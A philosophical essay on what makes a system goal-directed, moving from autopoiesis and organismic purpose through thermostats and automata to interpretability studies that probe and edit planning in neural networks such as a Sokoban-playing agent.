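Maturana and Varela defined an *autopoietic*, or self-producing, machine as a network of processes that produces components. Those components must continually regenerate the network and make it a distinct unit in space. A living cell is the standard example. Its chemistry makes the molecules of its membrane, and the membrane holds the chemistry together. A car doesn't qualify, since other processes made its parts. A crystal doesn't qualify either, because it is defined by a fixed arrangement of its components, not by the production of new ones. Maturana and Varela held that every living thing is self-producing and that every self-producing physical system is alive.

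According to Maturana and Varela, a self-producing machine specifies its own boundary as it operates, which would settle one of the choices that Abel and colleagues describe. For any other machine, the observer sets the boundary by deciding what counts as input and output. They add that when a machine's output affects its input through the environment, we are talking about a larger machine that includes the environment. By that reasoning, the machine that regulates temperature is the thermostat, the heater and the room together.

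In their view, purposes belong to the "domain of descriptions", even when a system produces itself. An observer who considers an earlier and a later state of a machine together may explain the later one by saying that the earlier one served to bring it about, but the machine just goes from each state to the next. They allowed that talk of purpose is useful. If someone tells you that a cabinet is for keeping milk cold, you can guess that it has insulation, a cooling unit and a door that seals. But that purpose isn't one of the things that make the cabinet work. They concluded that living things, like other machines, are "purposeless systems".

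This is a good argument against purpose as an extra cause alongside the physical ones, but a weaker one against the claim that living things are goal-directed. Maturana and Varela also wrote that a self-producing machine subordinates all its changes to maintaining its own organisation, and they classed it among the machines that keep some variable constant. A thermostat counts as goal-directed because it maintains a condition despite disturbances. By that standard a self-producing machine is goal-directed too, and its goal state is its own organisation. Maturana and Varela denied that calling this a purpose explains anything further.

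### Organisms with something to lose

Varela later took a different view. *Life after Kant* (Weber and Varela, 2002), published after Varela's death, argues that an organism's purposes are real and not something an observer adds.

The title of Weber and Varela's paper refers to Immanuel Kant, who doubted that a Newton would ever explain a blade of grass by mechanical causes alone. Kant thought that people have to think of organisms as natural purposes, but he didn't claim to know what lay behind this. Many later readers took him to mean that organisms are just mechanisms, which we may describe *as if* they had purposes. Weber and Varela hold instead that organisms really do have purposes.

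They draw on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who began with metabolism. Unlike a stone, which remains the same stone by keeping its matter, an organism has to keep exchanging its matter to remain the same organism, and it dies if the exchange stops. Jonas therefore said that an organism's existence is its own achievement. Because this achievement can fail at any time, some things are good for the organism and others are bad for it. He suggested that mortality brought value into an otherwise indifferent universe.

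Weber and Varela find two purposes in this. The basic one is that the organism maintains its own identity. The second follows from the first, because the organism's surroundings acquire meaning according to how they affect that identity. A sugar molecule has the same structure everywhere, but it is food only for something that can metabolise it. When a bacterium swims towards more sugar, it is swimming towards food, and on this view the bacterium is what makes the sugar food.

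If this is right, an organism itself determines most of the frame for describing it. Its membrane sets the boundary, its goal is to stay alive, and the relevant variables are those that affect whether it does. Other philosophers have developed the idea while relying less on Jonas. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* argues that science can account for biological purpose through the way an organism maintains and determines itself.

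Self-production seems to be all or nothing. A starving cell that is still making its own parts is producing itself, just as a well-fed one is, so self-production alone can't explain why the starving cell is doing worse. In a 2005 paper on autopoiesis and adaptivity, Di Paolo added the requirement that an organism register when it is drifting towards the limits of what it can survive, and act before it reaches them. This allows for an organism to do better or worse, and it comes close to the sensing and comparing that the machinery view emphasises.

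Even with this addition, survival doesn't identify all of an organism's goals. A person can survive a body temperature of 34 °C or 40 °C, but the body keeps its temperature close to 37 °C, so the limits of survival alone don't identify the narrower range it regulates. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, so defending the hive this way doesn't help that bee stay alive. Weber and Varela deny that they mean mere survival, and quote Jonas's question, "duration of what?" The sting makes sense if the identity that a bee maintains includes being a defender of its hive. But then something has to determine what belongs to that identity, and the bee's chemistry doesn't obviously do so.

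The boundary isn't unique either. Each cell in an animal makes its own membrane, and the animal as a whole also maintains itself. Weber and Varela say that a many-celled organism doesn't produce itself as a cell does, and that its unity comes from its nervous system. That may explain the unity of a dog, but an oak tree has no nervous system. Self-maintenance, like the dynamics of the four-state device, rules out many ways of dividing up the world but still leaves more than one.

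### Circles and candle flames

In *Living Systems*, Villalobos and Ward (2015) compare the later view with Maturana's and side with Maturana on one point. They mainly discuss the philosopher Evan Thompson, who builds on Weber and Varela's idea and connects an organism's purposes with the loop between sensing and moving. A bacterium's movements, for example, affect what it senses, which in turn affects how it moves.

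Villalobos and Ward reply that a circle, unlike an arrow, has no beginning, end or direction. The philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty had observed that each movement of an animal responds to a stimulus, but that the stimulus reaches the animal only because earlier movements exposed its sense organs. We can therefore call either the stimulus or the movement the start. Villalobos and Ward conclude that the loop of stimulus and movement isn't in itself directed at the environment, or at any other part of the loop. They compare this with asking whether a moving object is approaching or going away, which depends on the point of reference.

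The comparison is apt, but it proves less than they suggest. Whether a train is approaching depends on what we measure its distance from, but once we specify the next station, every observer will agree on whether the train is approaching it. Likewise, once someone asks about this bacterium and this patch of sugar, it is a fact that the distance between them tends to shrink.

A loop of parts can also have a direction in its states, even if no part comes first. In the loop formed by the room, the metal strip and the heater, the room warms from 10 °C to the band and doesn't go back. The loop also offsets the effect of an open window but follows a change to the dial, so it lacks the symmetry that Villalobos and Ward attribute to such loops.

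So the circle argument is an objection to the claim that the sugar *matters* to the bacterium, not to the claim that the bacterium's behaviour is goal-directed. Villalobos and Ward have a better example against the first claim. A candle flame needs oxygen or another gas that supports burning, while argon and nitrogen make no difference to it. Yet nobody thinks that oxygen is valuable from the flame's point of view. If a selective relationship with its surroundings isn't enough to give a flame a point of view, it isn't enough to give a bacterium one.

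Adding that the bacterium could die doesn't help either. A candle flame can go out, and until then its own heat melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it. Anyone who argues that organisms have purposes has to find a difference between a flame and a cell, and then explain why that difference makes the cell purposive. Villalobos and Ward allow that a closed loop and selective dependence might together be enough, but they think a defender of this view still has to explain why.

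One possible explanation is that we know purpose from our own experience of being alive, and other organisms are alive too. Villalobos and Ward describe this reasoning but leave its merits open, since they aim only to show that the loop doesn't justify it. The reasoning is plausible for dogs, which resemble us in many other ways, but for bacteria it rests almost entirely on their being alive, and whether that is relevant to having purposes is in dispute.

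### A test for self-maintenance

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, say that a flame doesn't produce or repair the things that keep it going. A candle flame, for example, doesn't make its wick and can't repair it. A cell, by contrast, makes the enzymes that control its chemistry and replaces them as they break down. They call a system autonomous if it regenerates the constraints that its continued existence depends on. A constraint here is a relatively lasting structure that channels faster processes.

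They call such a system goal-directed if it also tends to stay in, or return to, states that keep it viable. To be an agent, the system must also act in light of what has not yet happened. On their account, a system is not goal-directed if someone else assigned its goal or if it is merely relaxing to equilibrium. The first condition would exclude the thermostat, and the second would exclude the ball in the bowl.

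López-Díaz and Gershenson accept that these judgements depend on a choice of what to explain. A membrane, for example, is a constraint only relative to some process and over some period. But they propose a procedure for assessing closure "perspectivally without becoming arbitrary". (Closure here means that a system regenerates its own constraints, not that its present coarse state fixes the next one.) The investigator first declares the phenomenon, scale, period and proposed boundary, then identifies the constraints and maps which processes make or repair them. Next, the investigator disturbs each constraint to see whether it matters, and interrupts it to see whether the system restores it. Finally, the investigator repeats the work with other plausible boundaries and timescales. If the result changes completely each time, the evidence for closure is poor.

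They also suggest an index for one aspect of this, which concerns the parts that turn a signal into an effect. If *W*(*i*) is the importance of part *i*, the index is

Σ *W*(*i*) × internal(*i*) × functional(*i*) / Σ *W*(*i*).

Here internal(*i*) is 1 if processes inside the system make or maintain the part, and functional(*i*) is 1 if disturbing the part disrupts the link between signal and effect. Otherwise each is 0. In a thermostat, the metal strip and the electrical contact are functional, but the device neither makes nor maintains either, so the index is 0. If the thermostat could regrow its strip but not its contact, and the strip were three times as important as the contact, the index would be 0.75.

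The result depends on where we draw the boundary. If we draw it around the house, its residents and their tools, something inside the system maintains the strip, because the residents replace the thermostat when the strip wears out. López-Díaz and Gershenson could accept this. The thermostat would then belong to a larger self-maintaining system whose members want to be warm, which is roughly what people mean when they say that the thermostat's goal comes from its owner.

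A statistical method for finding boundaries would still leave us to choose which variables to model. Some researchers use a *Markov blanket*, which consists of a variable's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Once we know the values in the blanket, the other variables in the model give no further information about the one inside. If we model a simple thermostat that switches at exactly 20 °C, and include only the room's temperature, the strip and the heater, the strip's blanket consists of the room's temperature and the heater. If we add a candle that warms the strip and the mains supply, which also affects the heater, both join the blanket, although the thermostat hasn't changed. López-Díaz and Gershenson therefore treat a blanket as a description of dependencies within a model, whereas a cell builds and repairs its membrane whether or not anyone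 models it.

Their programme is still a proposal. They give the profiles they expect for self-reproducing chemical vesicles, slime moulds, nervous systems and machines built from living cells, but no measured scores. They say their measures would be too permissive if the vesicles came out as strongly agentive. Good measurements could establish which systems regenerate their own constraints, but Villalobos and Ward would still ask why doing so amounts to having a purpose.

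### Thermostats again

On the self-maintenance view, a thermostat has no goal of its own. It doesn't make its own parts, and keeping the room at 20 °C rather than 15 °C doesn't help it work better or longer. López-Díaz and Gershenson say that such a regulator's variables, sensors and standards of success all come from outside it, though they accept that it corrects deviations from a target.

The disagreement with Nagel is therefore smaller than it looks. He would call the heated room goal-directed because its temperature returns to between 19 and 21 °C after disturbances. Those who favour self-maintenance don't deny this, but they want to reserve the term for systems that also produce the standard by which they succeed or fail. That restriction is reasonable, since it separates a cell from both a stone and a thermostat. But it concerns whose goal it is, which doesn't affect whether the room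 stays in that temperature range.

An imaginary thermostat that repairs itself shows how much the two questions differ. Suppose it can rebuild its worn strip and contact from a store of metal, but only while the room is between −10 and 40 °C. It then has something like a stake in the room's temperature. If self-maintenance sets its goal, that goal is to keep the room between −10 and 40 °C. But the dial is still set to 19 to 21 °C, and the device still switches the heater at those temperatures. The narrower range describes its behaviour far better, even though its survival depends only on the wider one.

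An ordinary thermostat and one that can make its own replacement strips, set to the same temperature and placed side by side, would produce the same temperature logs for years. Nobody could tell from the logs which was which until a strip wore out or somebody removed one and waited to see whether the device made another.

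## What opening or altering the mechanism can show

Two devices can also leave identical records when one works out what to do and the other looks it up. Suppose a grid has nine cells, numbered 1 to 9 in rows of three, and someone can put a target in any cell. The first device is a table with 81 entries, which give the next move for each combination of position and target. For position 4 and target 6, the entry is "right". The second device is a program with a map of the grid. At each step it searches the map for a shortest route to the target and makes the first move of that route, choosing a sideways move first if routes tie. The table's entries follow the same preference, so the two devices behave alike in all 81 cases.

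If a wall is placed between cells 5 and 6 and a sensor adds it to the program's map, the program gets from 4 to 6 through 5, 2 and 3, taking four moves instead of two. The device that uses the table moves to cell 5, where the entry is still "right", and pushes against the wall forever. It gets stuck like this in 12 of the 81 cases, while the program never does.

Strictly speaking, the wall has only added a variable to the description of the behaviour, which doesn't reveal a difference in mechanism. The devices still behave identically whenever there is no wall, and a bigger table could copy the program again. A wall could separate neighbouring cells in 12 places, which makes 2¹² = 4,096 layouts, so a table with 4,096 × 81 = 331,776 entries would match the program in all of them.

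We can learn something about the mechanism from the wall if we also know how much memory the device has. A four-by-four grid has 24 places for walls, so its table would need about 4.3 billion entries, while the program would hardly change. If a device with a memory of a few thousand numbers copes with walls anywhere in that grid, it isn't using such a table. Failure is harder to interpret, because the program would also have pushed against the wall if it had lacked the sensor.

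Someone who opens the devices can learn more by editing them. Changing the table's entry for position 5 and target 6 to "left" makes two trips fail, because the device then moves back and forth between cells 4 and 5. If we add a wall between cells 5 and 6 to the program's map when the grid has none, the program takes a different route on 12 trips and still reaches the target every time. This single edit changes many moves in a coordinated way, as we would expect if the program uses the map to find its routes.

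### Machines that accept the same strings

In computer science, two automata can have different mechanisms but exactly the same behaviour. An automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, changing state as it goes, and accepts the string if it finishes in an accepting state. In a deterministic automaton, the current state and symbol determine the next state. A nondeterministic automaton may have several permitted next states, and it accepts a string if at least one permitted series of steps ends in an accepting state.

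A nondeterministic automaton with *n* + 1 states can accept exactly the strings of 0s and 1s in which the *n*th symbol from the end is 1. It stays in the first state and, at any 1, may move to the second, which amounts to guessing that this 1 is the *n*th symbol from the end. The other *n* states count the symbols from there.

A deterministic automaton can't guess, so it has to keep track of the last *n* symbols, which takes 2ⁿ states. It needs all of these states because any two different records of the last *n* symbols differ in some place, and further symbols can move that place to *n*th from the end, where the automaton must accept one string and reject the other. For *n* = 20, the nondeterministic automaton has 21 states and the deterministic one has 1,048,576, yet they accept the same strings.

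We can therefore call a machine *behaviourally* nondeterministic if the simplest account of what it accepts is a nondeterministic automaton, and *mechanistically* nondeterministic if its own transitions allow more than one next state. A deterministic machine that imitates a nondeterministic one is nondeterministic only behaviourally.

The same distinction applies to goal-directedness. A system is behaviourally goal-directed if we can predict its behaviour better by ascribing a goal to it than by using other explanations. It is mechanistically goal-directed if we can separate its insides into something that specifies the goal and a process that works towards it. The table with 331,776 entries is behaviourally as goal-directed as the search program, but only the program has a search process that works towards the target.

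A weakness of the analogy is that nobody can build a machine that always guesses right, so any physical version has to simulate the guessing by deterministic or random means. Counting states can also mislead us about the parts. A row of 20 on–off memory cells, each passing its symbol to the next, has 1,048,576 possible states, but an engineer could build the same automaton as a list with an entry for every state. To find out which design a device uses, we have to look at how its parts are arranged.

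If two devices agree in every possible situation, the difference inside them doesn't matter as long as both stay intact. But their agreement doesn't help us predict what they will do when a part breaks or someone edits the mechanism, and nobody can test every situation.

### Changing what actions do

The wall changed the effect of moving right from cell 5. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a general test based on such changes, by which something is an agent if it would change how it chooses its actions if their effects changed. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

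Their main example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but there is ice, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. The chances change if an experimenter alters the ice or moves the cheese:

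| *p* (goes the way it chose) | *q* (cheese on the right) | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% |

In the third row, the ice usually sends the mouse the wrong way, so a mouse that is after the cheese should choose left to slip right. The experimenter keeps each change in place for many trials, so the mouse can learn about it, and sees whether its choices change.

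The experimenter also breaks the link between the mouse's position and the cheese to find out what the mouse is after, for example by giving it cheese at random, regardless of where it ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to changes in the ice, its position mattered to it only as a means of getting cheese. The behavioural measure of MacDermott and colleagues has trouble separating means from ends like this.

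A thermostat fails the test. If someone replaced the heater in the model room with an equally strong cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on at 19 °C. When it is 5 °C outside, the room's temperature would fall towards −19 °C. But if the designers had known about the cooler, they would have wired the thermostat differently, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent. They say much the same about most systems that learn from rewards by trial and error. Once training ends, the policy no longer adapts, but training in a different world would have produced a different policy.

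This test is done without looking inside the mouse. The "mechanisms" that Kenton and colleagues intervene on are the rules by which one variable depends on another, such as the effect of the ice on the mouse's position. A table with four entries, one for each row above, would pass the test if something supplied it with *p* and *q*. So passing shows that a system's choices depend on what those choices lead to, but not whether anything inside the system represents the cheese. The proof that the method correctly identifies agents assumes that they make the best choice in every situation, which real mice don't.

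The verdict depends on the variables in the causal model, too. In another of their examples, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, someone builds the thermometer, and its readings are either correct or not. The method gives different answers for three choices of variables:

| Variables in the model | Decision | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
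| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

In the first model, the designer would draw a different blueprint if people began to measure temperature on another scale. The second model has no blueprint, so the same response appears as a change in the thermometer. The third has nothing that represents correctness, and the designer seems to care only about producing a certain kind of thermometer. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a goal is relative to a frame.

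These three verdicts are compatible because each describes part of the same chain from designer to reading. The thermostat is a harder case because including its designers in the system changes the answer from "no agent" to "an agent". But the two answers are about different systems, and an experimenter could check both.

### Reading goals from activations

Researchers often look inside a trained neural network with *probes*, small classifiers that learn to read some fact from the network's activations (the numbers its units produce while it runs). In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) tried to read goal-directedness this way.

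Xu and Rivera consider a policy more goal-directed if it is likely to be close to the best policy for a randomly chosen reward function, especially a *sparse* one. A sparse reward function gives rewards in only a few situations, so a system has to look far ahead to do well. They generate policies by two methods, one more goal-directed than the other, and train a classifier to tell which method produced a policy. If the classifier gives a probability *c* that a policy came from the more goal-directed method, the policy's score is *c*/(1 − *c*). A probability of 0.5 gives a score of 1, and 0.8 gives 4.

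The experiment on language models had to use a looser version of the comparison between dense and sparse reward. It used copies of Meta's Llama-2-7B, trained further on a set of school maths problems. Some copies learned from every token (a word or part of a word) in each text, which stood in for dense reward. Others learned from only one or ten random tokens per text, which stood in for sparse reward. The classifier learned to tell the two kinds of copy apart by their activations.

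Xu and Rivera then tested it on copies trained on a different set of maths problems. It correctly rated the one-token copies as the sparsest, then the ten-token copies, then the dense ones. Its accuracy on dense training was above 70%. It also classed a model trained on people's preferences between answers as sparse about 66% of the time, which is consistent with that kind of training giving only one signal per text.

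These results suggest that a model's training leaves a trace in its activations that carries over to new data. Linking this trace to goals also requires assuming that learning from one random token is like pursuing a sparse reward. The comparison seems weak. A player who is rewarded only at the end of a long game has to look ahead, whereas a model that learns from one random token is still trained on the right answer for that token. Over many texts, it receives the same kind of correction as the other copies, but less often. The classifier may only be detecting how much correction each copy received.

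In a simpler setting, Xu and Rivera found evidence against their own classifiers. A policy for their simulated taxi specifies an action in each of 500 states. They changed 70 to 80 of these actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops, but the classifiers rated the altered policies about as goal-directed as the originals. They wonder whether the definition of coherence behind this test was the right one. They also admit that outside toy examples they have no independent way to tell which systems are goal-directed, so they can't properly check their classifiers.

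Rajcic and Søgaard object to such probes in principle. Two systems may pursue the same goal through very different inner workings, so findings from probing one may not apply to the other. A goal may also lie partly outside the system. They imagine a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow.

The first objection is a good reason not to expect one probe to work for every system, but a probe could still work for a particular network. The second is partly about how we name the goal. If an experimenter puts out yellow wax and the mouse runs to it, we have learned that the mouse seeks yellow things, so we would try a probe for yellow.

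Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and tried to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. Their classifiers did no better than chance, and they conclude that goals are not directly encoded. But the classifiers used weights, the fixed strengths of a network's connections, rather than activations. Ten units in the same layer can be reordered in 3,628,800 ways without changing what the network does, and each order gives a different list of weights. Failing to find a pattern in such lists is weak evidence that the activations don't encode goals.

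### Editing a plan

Even when a probe is accurate, an experimenter has to change the information it reads to find out whether the network uses that information, as with the wall drawn on the program's map. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* with a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a single bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned by trial and error over 250 million steps, without being given a model of the game or a search procedure.

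Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. For each square, they trained probes to read the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer to either. Each probe read only the 32 activations for its square in one layer of the network. These probes did much better than probes that read the board itself, and their readings mostly joined up into routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the network wait five steps before moving, the routes matched its later moves more and more closely during the wait.

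For the main experiment, Bush and colleagues made 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. Without intervention, the network uses the short route. The researchers edited its activations during play. On the short route, they added the pattern the probe had learned for "never". At the start of the long route, they added the pattern for the direction leading along it. They counted an edit as successful only if the network solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made the same edits with random patterns of similar size.

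| Layer edited | Player's route: probe pattern | Player's route: random pattern | Box's route: probe pattern | Box's route: random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns varied a lot in how well they worked, but in the third layer the difference is large for both kinds of level. The edits gave the network a direction for only the first step of the long route. It found the rest of the way itself and still solved the puzzle, much as the search program reaches its target after someone draws a false wall on its map. This counts against the objection that the edits just drove the network away from certain squares. Bush and colleagues also give examples of the network changing its plan when real walls appear or disappear.

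Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out how a similar network builds its routes. Its activations form 96 channels, each with one value for every square. In 59 of these, which they call path channels, a high value on a square means the player or a box will move from there in a certain direction. They tested this by erasing what the channels had carried over from the previous step. Erasing all 59 path channels cut the network's success rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3%.

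The network extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it. If a box has two possible routes, the stronger one suppresses the other. When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections responsible for this suppression, both routes stayed active. This is closer to Drescher's choice process than anything a thermostat does, because the network constructs alternative routes and selects one. But the selection depends largely on which route connects with the target first, so the network is not simply comparing how good the outcomes would be.

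That detail affects which goals we should ascribe to the network. Its path channels contain no measure of a route's length. It usually takes short routes because they take less time to build, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this fact to make it choose the longer of two routes. An observer who saw its usual routes and knew that its training penalised every step might say that it aims to save steps. That description predicts ordinary play well, but it would not have predicted the choice of the longer route.

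Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a *mesa-optimiser*, a system that has learned to pursue goals through internal reasoning. Their evidence that it builds and uses routes to the targets is strong. They are more cautious about probes, which they say also pick up activations that only correlate with the plan. Directly editing the player's path channels changed its next move as intended 53% of the time, compared with 21% for probe-based edits.

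*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* studies how GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, navigates a grid drawn in text. Probes, which read the model's activations without altering them, recovered a rough map of the grid with about 70% of the cells correct. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right according to this map. This suggests that some errors come from an inaccurate map rather than the lack of a goal. Some of these matches could be luck, though, because two of the four possible moves in an open grid often lead towards the goal.

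The researchers then replaced some of the model's activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was in a different place. This changed the model's moves only when they did it in every layer at once, and only at the tokens describing the grid or just before the model's answer. Editing a single layer at the tokens where the probes had found the map made no difference, so the experiment gives no evidence that the model was using that copy of the map.

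The Sokoban experiments also depend on some interpretation, since "never" and "push right" are the researchers' names for patterns of numbers. Anyone who swapped the names for "left" and "right" would predict the wrong move after an edit, so the names are not arbitrary. Dennett's Martians could still describe each edit and its effects using only activations and moves, but they would have to calculate the effect of every new edit from scratch.
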